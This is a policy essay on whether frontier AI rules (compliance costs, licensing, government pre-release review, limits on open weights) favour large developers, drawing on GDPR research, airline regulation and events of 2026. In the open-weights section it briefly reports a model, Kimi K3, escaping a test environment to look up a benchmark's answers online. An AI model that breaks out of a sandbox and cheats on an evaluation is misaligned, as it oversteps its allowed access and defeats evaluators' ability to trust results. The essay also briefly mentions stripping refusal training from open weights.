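Few estimates exist of what it costs to comply with frontier safety rules. There are more for the EU's AI Act, which covers many ordinary uses of AI as well as the largest models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites two of them. In 2021 Laurer and co-authors estimated that compliance could account for up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system. In 2024 Koh and co-authors put the cost for some types of system at up to €400,000. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) attributes such costs to paying experts to interpret the law and then developers to change the system.

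Both figures are upper limits for AI systems in general, and they imply very different costs for a frontier model. If training costs $1 billion, 17% is $170 million, which would lower n + 1 by about 7.5% in the entry model. A cost of €400,000 would make no noticeable difference. Paperwork costs don't grow in proportion to training costs, so the percentage is probably far too high for the frontier. The cost of safety tests might grow with the model, though, because larger models cost more to run and have more dangerous abilities to test for.

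The cost of complying with AI rules is hard to estimate. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, examines official estimates for new Californian privacy rules and for an AI reporting rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. The author calls compliance cost estimates "notoriously unreliable", and as an alternative asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours the work would take in the first year and afterwards. According to a LessWrong version of the article, the chatbots consistently predicted much higher costs than the official estimates.

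The chatbots had no company accounts to consult, so their answers are guesses, and a chatbot playing a careful compliance officer may overestimate the work a real company would do. But an official who wants a rule to pass has a reason to underestimate its cost. Companies that have complied with a rule for a year could settle the question by publishing what they spent.

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose complying with a disclosure law takes 20 full-time staff per company, at $500,000 each, or $10 million a year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies as large frontier developers, so together they would spend between $50 million and $80 million a year. For a company with revenue of $500 million, just large enough to face the law's fullest duties, the cost would be 2% of revenue. That is a noticeable expense, but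 much less than the cost of training a competitive model. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis dealt with costs to the state, several of which it described as "unknown but potentially significant".

Rules about how people use AI could be harder on small companies than rules about how developers train it. Howard preferred to regulate use. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that relying too heavily on rules about use could spread "an undue compliance burden to firms throughout the economy". A hundred thousand businesses might each have to assess the risks of the same model, even though its developer could have done most of that work once.

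Korinek and Vipra think the AI Act could burden small developers with documentation and risk management, but could also help them by making larger competitors disclose more.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers better evidence, because researchers have been able to study its effects. This EU law limits how companies collect and use personal data. It took effect on 25 May 2018, two years after the EU adopted it, and it covers companies anywhere that handle EU residents' personal data. Fines can reach 4% of global revenue.

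Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that websites use for advertising, hosting and audience measurement. During 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. One week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, the average site had cut its vendors by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites tended to keep the largest vendors, so the HHI, a measure of market concentration, rose by 17% for all vendors, from 146 to 171, and by 25% for advertising vendors. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and then dropped one, it kept Google 98.9% of the time.

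By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and their overall concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels, but the HHI for advertising was still 6.3% higher. The recovery is hard to interpret because websites had been adding vendors for years, and this growth may have hidden a lasting effect of the law. Johnson and colleagues had no good group of unaffected websites for comparison. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and some sites may have gone back to their old vendors because nobody was enforcing the law.

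Many of the small vendors lost business because their customers chose to keep the large ones, perhaps because the large ones offered a better product or seemed less of a legal risk. The small vendors could have lost this business even if complying with GDPR had cost them nothing, so the entry model doesn't describe what happened to them.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found much larger effects on entry. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2%. The researchers often discovered apps months after launch, which could have made recent entry look too low. To correct for this, they compared groups of apps found within the same number of quarters after launch.

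Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. Of these, 85% listed administrative burdens among the challenges of compliance and 48% listed additional costs. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the harm.

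The apps that disappeared mostly had few users. The greater loss came from apps that nobody launched. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, a costly law would discourage only the bad ones. Janßen and colleagues estimated that the fall in entry would reduce consumers' benefit from apps by 32% in the long run. This is strong evidence against the entry model's implication that a market can lose many of its companies with little harm to its customers.

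The study's weakness is that GDPR covered apps all over the world, which left hardly any unaffected apps for comparison. Entry had also started to fall before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues expected this, because developers who know a law is coming may not start work. They also found a similar fall in Apple's app store, but anything else that affected both stores at that time would have produced the same pattern.

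*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, by Jia, Jin and Wagman, compared venture capital deals in the EU with deals in the United States and elsewhere between January 2014 and April 2019. Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was 30.3% for companies up to three years old and about 31% for those that relied most on data. The effects were largest in the first six months, though some lasted longer.

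This kind of comparison removes the effect of anything that hit both places equally, such as a worldwide fall in investment. But it can exaggerate the damage if investors moved their money from one place to the other. If Europe and the United States each had 100 deals a month and a law moved five of Europe's deals to the United States, Europe would have 95 and the United States 105. Europe would have fallen by about 10% relative to the United States but lost only 5% of its deals.

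### Does this apply to rules that exempt small companies?

All three studies show that a law with good aims can hurt small companies, so it would be wrong to dismiss the centralisation argument as an excuse. But GDPR applies to a student who makes an app as well as to Google, while the heaviest duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to large frontier developers. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), neither law is "scoped to apply to small developers".

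The sums are also very different for apps and AI models. In the entry model, a rule would have to multiply the fixed cost by about 2.25 to remove a third of the companies in a crowded market. Hiring a lawyer and a data protection officer could easily raise the fixed cost that much for an app that one person built in a few weeks. For an AI model that costs $1 billion to develop, the rule would have to add $1.25 billion. GDPR also reduced what many apps could earn, because it limited the use of personal data for advertising, whereas a duty to publish a safety plan doesn't take away a developer's main source of income.

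The study of website vendors is harder to dismiss, because an exemption doesn't stop customers from preferring large suppliers. A hospital choosing between two AI models may trust a company that must publish safety reports more than an exempt newcomer that publishes none. The newcomer could publish them voluntarily, but then it would pay the cost that lawmakers meant to spare it. This would be a reason to offer small developers free templates and cheap standard tests rather than abolish the duty for large developers, which would remove information that the hospital finds useful.

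Jia and Wagman suggest that some investors held back because they didn't know what regulators would accept as compliance. A vague AI law could likewise deter investors from backing companies it wouldn't cover. A clear revenue threshold at least lets a start-up's founders tell investors that the law doesn't apply to their company yet.

### Growing past the threshold

Some critics worry that applying rules only above a threshold penalises companies for growing past it. Suppose a law costs each company it covers $10 million a year and applies once annual revenue reaches $500 million. A company that keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of revenue as profit would need another $50 million of revenue to make up for the cost. It would make less profit with revenue of $520 million than with $499 million.

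A company that grows slowly might therefore stay small on purpose. But an AI company that doubles its revenue every year would grow from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks, and it would be foolish to give up that growth to save $10 million. Lawmakers could also phase the duties in so that a company's costs don't jump when it crosses the threshold.

Thresholds based on computing power could distort decisions more, because a developer can train a model just below the limit. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, shares Newsom's worry about small models and adds that such thresholds could catch harmless systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. A threshold that combines computing power and revenue protects small companies better, but it does not cover dangerous small models.

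### Who pays in the end

Large developers may pass their costs on to customers, including start-ups that build products on frontier models. How much they pass on depends on the kind of cost. In the entry model, a company selling the most profitable amount has no reason to sell less when its fixed costs rise, so prices go up only if the rule drives a competitor out. With free entry, the price settles at c + √(bF), so a 1% increase in the fixed cost raises the margin over c by about 0.5%.

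By contrast, companies would pass on to customers part of any cost that rises with use. If a rule made developers check every answer for dangerous content and this added $1 to the cost of each unit, the price would rise by n/(n + 1) dollars, where n is the number of companies. With five companies, that is about 83 cents. Exempt competitors could keep their old prices, which would give them a small advantage over the leaders.

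Start-ups that adapt another company's model might not suffer. Qian and colleagues modelled one developer supplying two competing companies, which adapt its model and sell the result to consumers. When computing became cheaper, consumers and the developer gained, but the two companies' profits sometimes fell. Higher running costs might therefore hurt consumers more than the companies that serve them.

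A frontier developer with $10 billion of revenue could recover the full $10 million from its customers by raising prices by only 0.1%. The start-ups that use its models would see much larger price changes each time it released a new model.

### Whether exemptions last

A fixed computing threshold can quickly come to cover smaller developers. According to Korinek and Vipra's figures, the computing power used for frontier models had grown 4.1-fold per year for 15 years. A developer that uses a sixteenth as much as the leaders and grows at that rate will reach the leaders' present level in about two years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an Epoch AI count of 30 models trained with at least 10^25 operations by early 2025, six of them released in the previous two months.

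Revenue thresholds go out of date more slowly than computing thresholds. With inflation at 3% a year, a $500 million threshold would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years, which is still far more revenue than a small start-up has. If a duty applies only to companies above both thresholds, a start-up that passes the computing threshold remains exempt until it also passes the revenue threshold.

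Legislators can also lower a threshold deliberately. This is the more serious worry, because a rule that costs $10 million to follow does almost no harm to competition at the frontier but could devastate a market of small companies. SB 53 requires California's technology department to review the law's definitions every year from January 2027 and recommend any changes, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The department might recommend raising or lowering the threshold, but the definitions are in the statute, so the legislature would have to vote to change them. Start-ups and their investors could fight that vote, and their campaign against SB 1047 suggests that they would.

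## Licences and approval before release

A licensing authority can directly limit the number of competitors by refusing a release, delaying it or attaching conditions. Under a transparency law, by contrast, a company can usually still release its model after publishing an alarming safety report.

How often a licence requirement keeps companies out depends on the grounds for refusal. Anyone who passes the test can have a driving licence, however many drivers there already are. New York City, by contrast, has long limited the number of taxi medallions, so even a safe driver may have to buy or rent one from someone else. Supporters of AI licences tend to describe something like a driving test, while critics expect something like the medallions.

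### The proposals of 2023

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would introduce if in charge. Altman wanted an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023). He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape. In his milder written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements". Registration might only tell officials who was building what.

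Altman wanted a licensing agency as AI approached artificial general intelligence, but said that the models of 2023 did not need one. He thought a licensing threshold based on computing power would be easiest, but preferred one based on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, researchers and open-source projects, and said that regulatory pressure should fall mainly on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

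Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous to have so few companies at the frontier. Altman replied that it had benefits as well as dangers because fewer developers would be easier to watch, though consumers needed a choice. Critics could fairly quote this against him, since the head of a leading company was saying that having few competitors was partly good for safety. However, he was predicting that there would be few developers and did not ask the agency to limit their number.

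People at the hearing also saw the danger of regulatory capture. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that the companies would "run circles around" an agency without its own scientific experts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supported licensing, but feared rules so burdensome "that only the big players can do it".

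Two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring the government's prior approval would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reports. This counts against the view that he wanted licences as protection from competitors, because OpenAI had more serious competitors in 2025 than in 2023. But he may have been adapting to a new administration, in which case we can infer little about his aims from either statement.

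The other main target of the centralisation argument was *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors published in July 2023. They wanted governments to develop safety standards, require developers to register and report, and ensure that they complied. Licensing was one way to ensure compliance, along with voluntary certification and a regulator that could impose fines. They thought licences would be justified only for the riskiest AI work, and only if other methods seemed inadequate and there was evidence of possible large-scale harm. They wrote that licensing the models of 2023 might be an excessive burden.

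The paper describes two kinds of licence. A licence to deploy would resemble the approval a drug company needs before selling a drug. But thieves might steal a model before its release, and a developer might use a dangerous model internally without selling it. Anderljung and his co-authors therefore also considered a licence to develop, which could require good security and a risk assessment before training began. They pointed out that American law already requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and registration for most people who handle the most dangerous pathogens.

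They acknowledged that licensing "could have the effect of centralizing power with the companies licensed" to build the most capable systems. They suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply, powers to stop companies abusing a dominant position, and government support for wide access to low-risk AI. These remedies would help small companies that could not afford the process and customers who faced a dominant supplier, but not a developer whose application the authority had refused.

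One part of the paper's proposal would favour challengers over leaders. An ability would count as dangerous only if the model significantly increased the risk of harm compared with what people could already do without it. The first model that could help a novice make a nerve agent might count as dangerous under this test. A second model with the same ability and safeguards would add less risk if the first were already on sale, so it should be less likely to count as dangerous.

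### Whether licensing could work

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had already answered Altman in June 2023. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argued that malicious developers would ignore the law. Governments could try to catch them by making data centres report customers who used a lot of computing power. But training costs were falling, so officials would have to watch ever smaller users, and eventually more people could afford to train a dangerous model than anyone could police. They thought licensing would gain governments "a few years of time" at most.

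They gave two examples of how cheap training had become. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold. Falcon, one of the best open-source language models of 2023, was trained on 384 chips for 60 days. At the lowest price they found, $1.44 per chip per hour, that training would cost about $800,000.

Falcon is a weak example against a licence for the frontier. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 was about fifty times as high, so a threshold set at the level of the best models would not have covered Falcon. The point about falling costs is stronger, but how strong depends on how fast they fall. A 44-fold fall in seven years is about 1.7-fold a year, and at that rate a billion-dollar model would take 13 years to become a million-dollar one. The policy analyst Dean Ball estimated in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial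 Intelligence* that a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper every year, which would shorten the 13 years to three.

Even three years might be useful if people spent them repairing vulnerable software or making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. Anderljung and his co-authors accepted that licensing would work only for a limited time. They wrote that if millions of people could build frontier models, governments might have to concentrate on how people use AI and on defences against it.

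Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. Thousands of apps would then share the same security flaws, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's AI might face the same AI at every other employer. Those companies would also have great influence over what chatbots say, and so over public opinion. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the lobbying for licences was itself a form of regulatory capture, and they preferred that academics, companies and charities all build and test advanced models.

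The two halves of their case are in some tension, because a licence that nobody can enforce can't keep competitors out. Both could be true if honest developers obeyed the law and dishonest ones did not, which is plausible because officials can easily find a company that has an office and advertises for customers. The damage to competition would then be more certain than the gain in safety. But the argument is weaker at the frontier, because few criminals can hide a billion-dollar training run.

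Their evidence of concentration also points to the problem with premise 3. They noted that thousands of apps already depended on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released without needing a licence.

Some critics thought Altman's proposal covered too little. A response published by Brookings argued that licences would be especially inadequate if they applied only to the most capable models. Lawmakers can't easily satisfy both sets of critics, because a licence that covered smaller models would cover many more small companies.

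Another doubt is about the comparison with medicines, which Marcus had recommended to the Senate. *An FDA for AI?*, by Carpenter and Ezell, uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a company must carry out a minimum set of experiments and the government's permission depends at least partly on them. Carpenter, who helped set the stricter tests for capture, concluded with Ezell that a simple version of this system would suit frontier AI badly.

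### The Civil Aeronautics Board

American aviation is a useful test because the government has controlled it in two very different ways. From 1938 to 1978, an airline needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board to run scheduled passenger flights between states. The airline had to prove that it was "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service and that "the public convenience and necessity" required it. Existing airlines could argue at the hearings that a newcomer would take their passengers, and the board often treated this as a reason to refuse. The board also approved fares and assigned routes, so even established airlines could not compete freely.

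In 1971 Stigler criticised the board's record on new major airlines, and that record did not improve before deregulation. A Senate inquiry led by Edward Kennedy counted 79 applications to enter the scheduled airline business between 1950 and 1974, and the board granted none. It did let some small airlines serve minor routes. Meanwhile, mergers reduced the 16 original trunk airlines, which flew the main domestic routes, to 10.

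Delay could keep an airline out of a market as effectively as refusal. In 1967 World Airways asked to fly between New York and Los Angeles at low fares. The Civil Aeronautics Board considered the application for more than six years and then dismissed it because the evidence had become stale.

The board had no authority over flights within a single state, so we can compare the airlines it regulated with those it didn't. Pacific Southwest Airlines in California and Southwest Airlines in Texas charged roughly half as much as the board-regulated airlines on routes of similar length. Good weather and busy routes may explain part of this difference, but the difference is still strong evidence that the board kept fares high.

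Congress voted to end these controls in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Southwest began to fly outside Texas in 1979, and new airlines such as People Express entered the market. Fares fell, as Coulter says. But many of the new airlines failed or were sold to larger ones, and after several rounds of mergers, four companies now carry most domestic passengers. One of them is Southwest, which the old rules would have kept out of most of the country. Removing the barrier let new competitors in, but it didn't guarantee that there would be many forty years later.

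### Safety certification

Throughout this period airlines also had to meet safety rules. In 1958 Congress assigned these to a separate agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA checks an airline's aircraft, maintenance, training and crews, while the Department of Transportation checks its finances, management and ownership. Neither agency considers whether travellers need another airline, and neither can refuse an applicant on the grounds that it would take business from existing airlines. After 1978, new airlines entered the market despite these checks.

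But a frontier developer resembles an aircraft manufacturer more than an airline, and the FAA also has to certify each new type of aircraft. Two companies, Boeing and Airbus, make nearly all of the world's large passenger jets. Certification takes years and must discourage some newcomers, but it is probably not the main reason for the duopoly, because designing a large jet and building the factories can cost more than $10 billion before the first sale. Airlines and manufacturers both need FAA certification, yet there are many airlines and very few manufacturers, much as the entry model would predict for industries with such different fixed costs.

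### Amodei's proposal

Amodei based his proposal on the FAA in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay. He wrote that transparency had been the right policy while the risks were unclear, but that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had shown they were real. He argued that qualified outsiders should now test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

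| | Civil Aeronautics Board | Aircraft certification | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an applicant must show | Fitness to fly and a public need for the service | A design that meets safety standards | No unacceptable risk in four areas |
| Can officials refuse because there are enough competitors? | Yes | No | No |
| Do officials control prices? | Yes | No | No |
| How precise is the test? | Vague | Detailed, with decades of accidents to learn from | Still to be settled |

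The proposal is much more like safety certification than like the board. Amodei would limit the blocking power to the four dangers and wants protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A regulator that rejected a safe model because the market already had five good ones would break the rules he suggests.

The weakness of licensing is that its test would be imprecise. Engineers know a great deal about how much stress a wing can bear, but nobody knows nearly as much about when a model might escape control. A vague standard gives officials more freedom to favour one company, even if the law forbids it. A rigid standard has the opposite problem. In a footnote about Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, Amodei warns that if the list of requirements is rigid, those that matter very little could easily take up 95% of the compliance work. That wasted work would be a heavier burden for a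 new company.

A rule on the fourth danger, automated research, also needs careful drafting. A company that is behind might rely on automated research to catch up, and a ban on releasing models that are good at it could stop the company from selling its most useful product. If the leading companies could keep using similar models internally, they would gain an advantage. Amodei's essay discusses blocking releases but does not cover how the rules would affect new competitors.

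Amodei would let either a government agency or private organisations do the testing, provided that the government authorised and inspected the private ones. The FAA similarly lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the company's aircraft, including the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Copying the FAA therefore risks lax certification as well as certification that keeps competitors out.

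### Approval without a licensing law

The federal government began reviewing models before Congress passed any such law. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give officials access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly said it created no licensing requirement, but the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) called the review "not-so 'voluntary'".

The events of that summer support the firm's description. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) recounts that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI released them to the public on 9 July, after what it called a green light from the government. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Altman did not explain the changes. He said testing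 was good as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick". Anthropic fared worse because it could not restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models that export controls had shut down, until it added new safeguards.

By September the administration had reviewed Astra, OpenAI's next model, but still did not plan to publish its rules for the reviews. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) points out that companies outside the process therefore did not know the rules. In October, Adam Conner called the arrangement "de facto" licensing. His *The Many Open Questions* (2026) says that outsiders did not even know which models it covered.

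This process is less open than that of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which held hearings and published its decisions. A start-up that has never met the officials can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen, and its investors can't judge how long approval will take. So far, though, the known delays have affected two of the leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Smaller companies were harmed most clearly as customers. While GPT-5.6 was available only to vetted organisations, everyone else had to compete with them using older models. Howard predicted this division between full and restricted access in 2023.

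Both the left and the right have objected to this arrangement. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, wants Congress to replace it with a power to restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) opposes any approval agency for AI, because such an agency would probably punish companies out of political favour. This worry differs from capture, because officials who use approvals to reward friends could leave AI concentrated in a few companies even if every AI company had opposed the system.

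### Private certifiers

In a 2025 paper, Ball proposes a way to check developers without giving any authority a veto. The government would authorise private bodies to certify that a developer takes more care than the law would otherwise require. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. The certifiers would examine the whole company, because Ball thinks individual models change too quickly to be a good basis for regulation.

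Nobody would need a certificate to release a model, so the scheme could not exclude competitors the way the Civil Aeronautics Board did. It could still favour large companies. Suppose that misuse costs developers an average of 50 cents per customer in damages each year, and that certification costs $5 million a year. A developer with 100 million customers would buy the certificate and cut its cost to 5 cents per customer. One with 2 million customers would expect to pay only $1 million in damages, so it would not buy the certificate, and its cost would stay at 50 cents per customer. Large customers might also refuse to buy from uncertified developers, which would make certification less voluntary in practice.

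Ball would let the government authorise as many certifiers as it wished, who would compete on price, technical standards and methods of checking. Competition would make certificates cheaper for small developers. It could also encourage certifiers to be lenient, a danger critics also saw in Anthropic's draft bill. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

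The problem could be worse in AI because it has so few large customers. A certifier whose only clients were three frontier developers of equal size would lose a third of its income if one left. Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom and relies on government oversight. One useful rule would be that if a certifier lost its authorisation for being too lenient, all its clients would lose their legal protection until another body had certified them. Developers would then have a reason to avoid the most lenient certifier.

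A certifier that a large developer had captured might adopt standards that only that developer could meet. A newcomer could then apply to another certifier, if there were several. A single government agency would leave the newcomer nowhere else to apply, but it would also prevent large developers from looking for a more lenient examiner.

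## Limits on open-weight models

A limit on open weights would stop a company from letting anyone download its model, but the company could still sell access to it over the internet. A licensing authority, by contrast, can block a model's release in any form. The narrower limit may still affect competition more than it first appears to, because other companies can do things with a downloaded model that no closed developer would let them do.

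### What open weights do for competition

If a start-up builds a medical assistant on a closed model, the model's developer can raise the price, change the model without warning, cut the start-up off or launch a competing assistant. With an open-weight model, the start-up can keep the version it has tested and adapt it using records that never leave the hospital. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, lists these advantages. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes open models as "a dependable base that providers can’t change or deprecate".

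Open weights also push prices down. If the licence allows it, any cloud company can offer the same open model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. AISI compared what pairs of models cost to use on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. At advertised prices, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. Closed developers have to consider such alternatives when they set prices.

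A company can also start from someone else's open model instead of training one from scratch. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving its earlier model, Kimi K3, much more training, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Another company with K3's weights could try the same without paying for the original training run, which would greatly reduce the fixed cost of entering the market.

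Most small businesses would have to rent a cloud company's computers to run Kimi K3, because its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. The model also came with a restrictive licence, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports. If competing cloud companies push the price of a model down to its running cost, the developer can't recover the cost of training it and may stop publishing its best work.

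### Why safety researchers worry

Besides monitoring its customers, a closed developer can repair a safeguard that fails and withdraw a model that proves dangerous. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. People can also remove the safeguards from their own copies, for example by undoing the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

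Some faults become known only after a model is released. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot had already published the weights, so it could not have recalled the model if the escape had been a sign of something worse.

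Hacking is the most immediate concern. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the open model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. AISI regards the delay between closed and open models as time for defenders to find and repair weaknesses with the best closed models, before criminals get similar tools without safeguards.

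The dispute is about the most capable open models. Most open models can't do anything very dangerous, and none of this is a reason to restrict them. Amodei himself calls such models "a public good" in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026.

### Rules that limit open weights without naming them

A law that doesn't mention model weights can still make it impossible to publish them, for example by making developers liable for modified copies. Suppose 10,000 people modify a company's published model, and each modified copy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $500 million of damage. If the company is liable for every copy, it faces a 1% chance of a $500 million claim, and can do nothing to reduce that chance after release. A large company could survive the claim, but most start-ups could not. Lawmakers can avoid this by making people responsible for their own modifications, as SB 1047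 did for the most expensive ones.

Requiring developers to be able to shut down their models can have the same effect. Developers can't switch off a copy running on someone else's computers, so if the law requires them to be able to stop every copy, no open release can comply. SB 1047's shutdown requirement worried open-source developers for this reason until Senator Wiener amended it to cover only copies under the developer's control.

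Security rules can also conflict with open release, since a developer can't both protect weights from theft and give them away. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore ends the security duty when a developer publishes the weights. It also exempts any model less capable than one that people can already download.

It is harder to draft safety tests that don't disadvantage open models. Suppose a model could help someone make a pathogen, but its developer has a filter that blocks nearly all such requests. A regulator could reasonably approve the closed version and reject the open one, because users could run the open version without the filter. The decision would be based on a difference in risk, not favouritism, but it would still remove an open competitor and leave a closed one.

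Rules on distillation could restrict open models too. American officials accuse Chinese companies of using it to copy American models cheaply. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a warning from advocates of open models that treating distillation as theft could in practice restrict models that companies developed independently. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the complaint hard to understand from an industry that has been sued over training on allegedly pirated books.

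Safety rules don't always favour closed models, however. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of new models in 2026 left out open-source ones. The resulting delays therefore affected OpenAI and Anthropic, while developers of open models could publish without waiting.

### The open letter of July 2026

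Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, and Silicon Valley was alarmed at how close it came to the best American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese developers. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered requiring American companies to get a licence to use several Chinese developers' models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, describes growing speculation that the administration would restrict open models.

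On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations replied with the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia led the letter, and the other signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Palantir, IBM, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. They argued that open weights create competition among cloud companies, chipmakers and app developers as well as among the companies that train models. They admitted that nobody can control weights after release, but said that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They added that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

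The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They did not say when restrictions would no longer be premature. They also defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted laws aimed narrowly at its unlawful use.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign the first version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, called them the closed-model leaders who would gain most from a crackdown. Their absence fitted the centralisation argument until OpenAI and Google signed about three days later. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) then described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. By August there were more than 200 signatories,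 including Amazon but still not Anthropic.

Within days of the letter, Amodei wrote that a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models would do nothing about his two main fears. One is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, which it could do in secret. The other is that someone will use AI for a cyberattack or a biological attack, and such people are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He conceded that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition" but said this had never been his goal.

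He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control. But he rejected the claims that open models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release, and spoke well of industry proposals to exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities.

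Amodei also supports tighter controls on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation, and these measures would affect competition too. The strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which he believes owe much of their progress to American chips and distillation. If the measures worked as he hopes, the best open models would fall further behind, and Anthropic would face weaker competition even without a ban on open models. He may well support the measures for the security reasons he gives, but they would still have this effect.

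Every company in the dispute took a position that suited its business:

| Company | Position on the letter | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Led it | More buyers for its chips, because customers can run open models on their own hardware |
| Microsoft | Signed at the start | More customers for its cloud service, which can run anyone's open models |
| Meta | Signed at the start | Pressure on competitors that depend on selling access to their models |
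| Hugging Face and Mistral | Signed at the start | Protection for businesses built on open models |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Signed at the start | Cheaper AI for the start-ups they own shares in |
| OpenAI and Google | Signed a few days later | Goodwill at little cost, because the letter doesn't oblige them to publish anything |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Higher prices for its closed models if open ones become scarcer |

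Amazon has interests on both sides. It owns part of Anthropic, but it also rents out computers that can run open models, and on 1 December it published the weights of its own model, Ergo. Open models posed no immediate commercial threat to Anthropic. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) noted that businesses were still paying premium prices for Anthropic's models despite complaints about cost.

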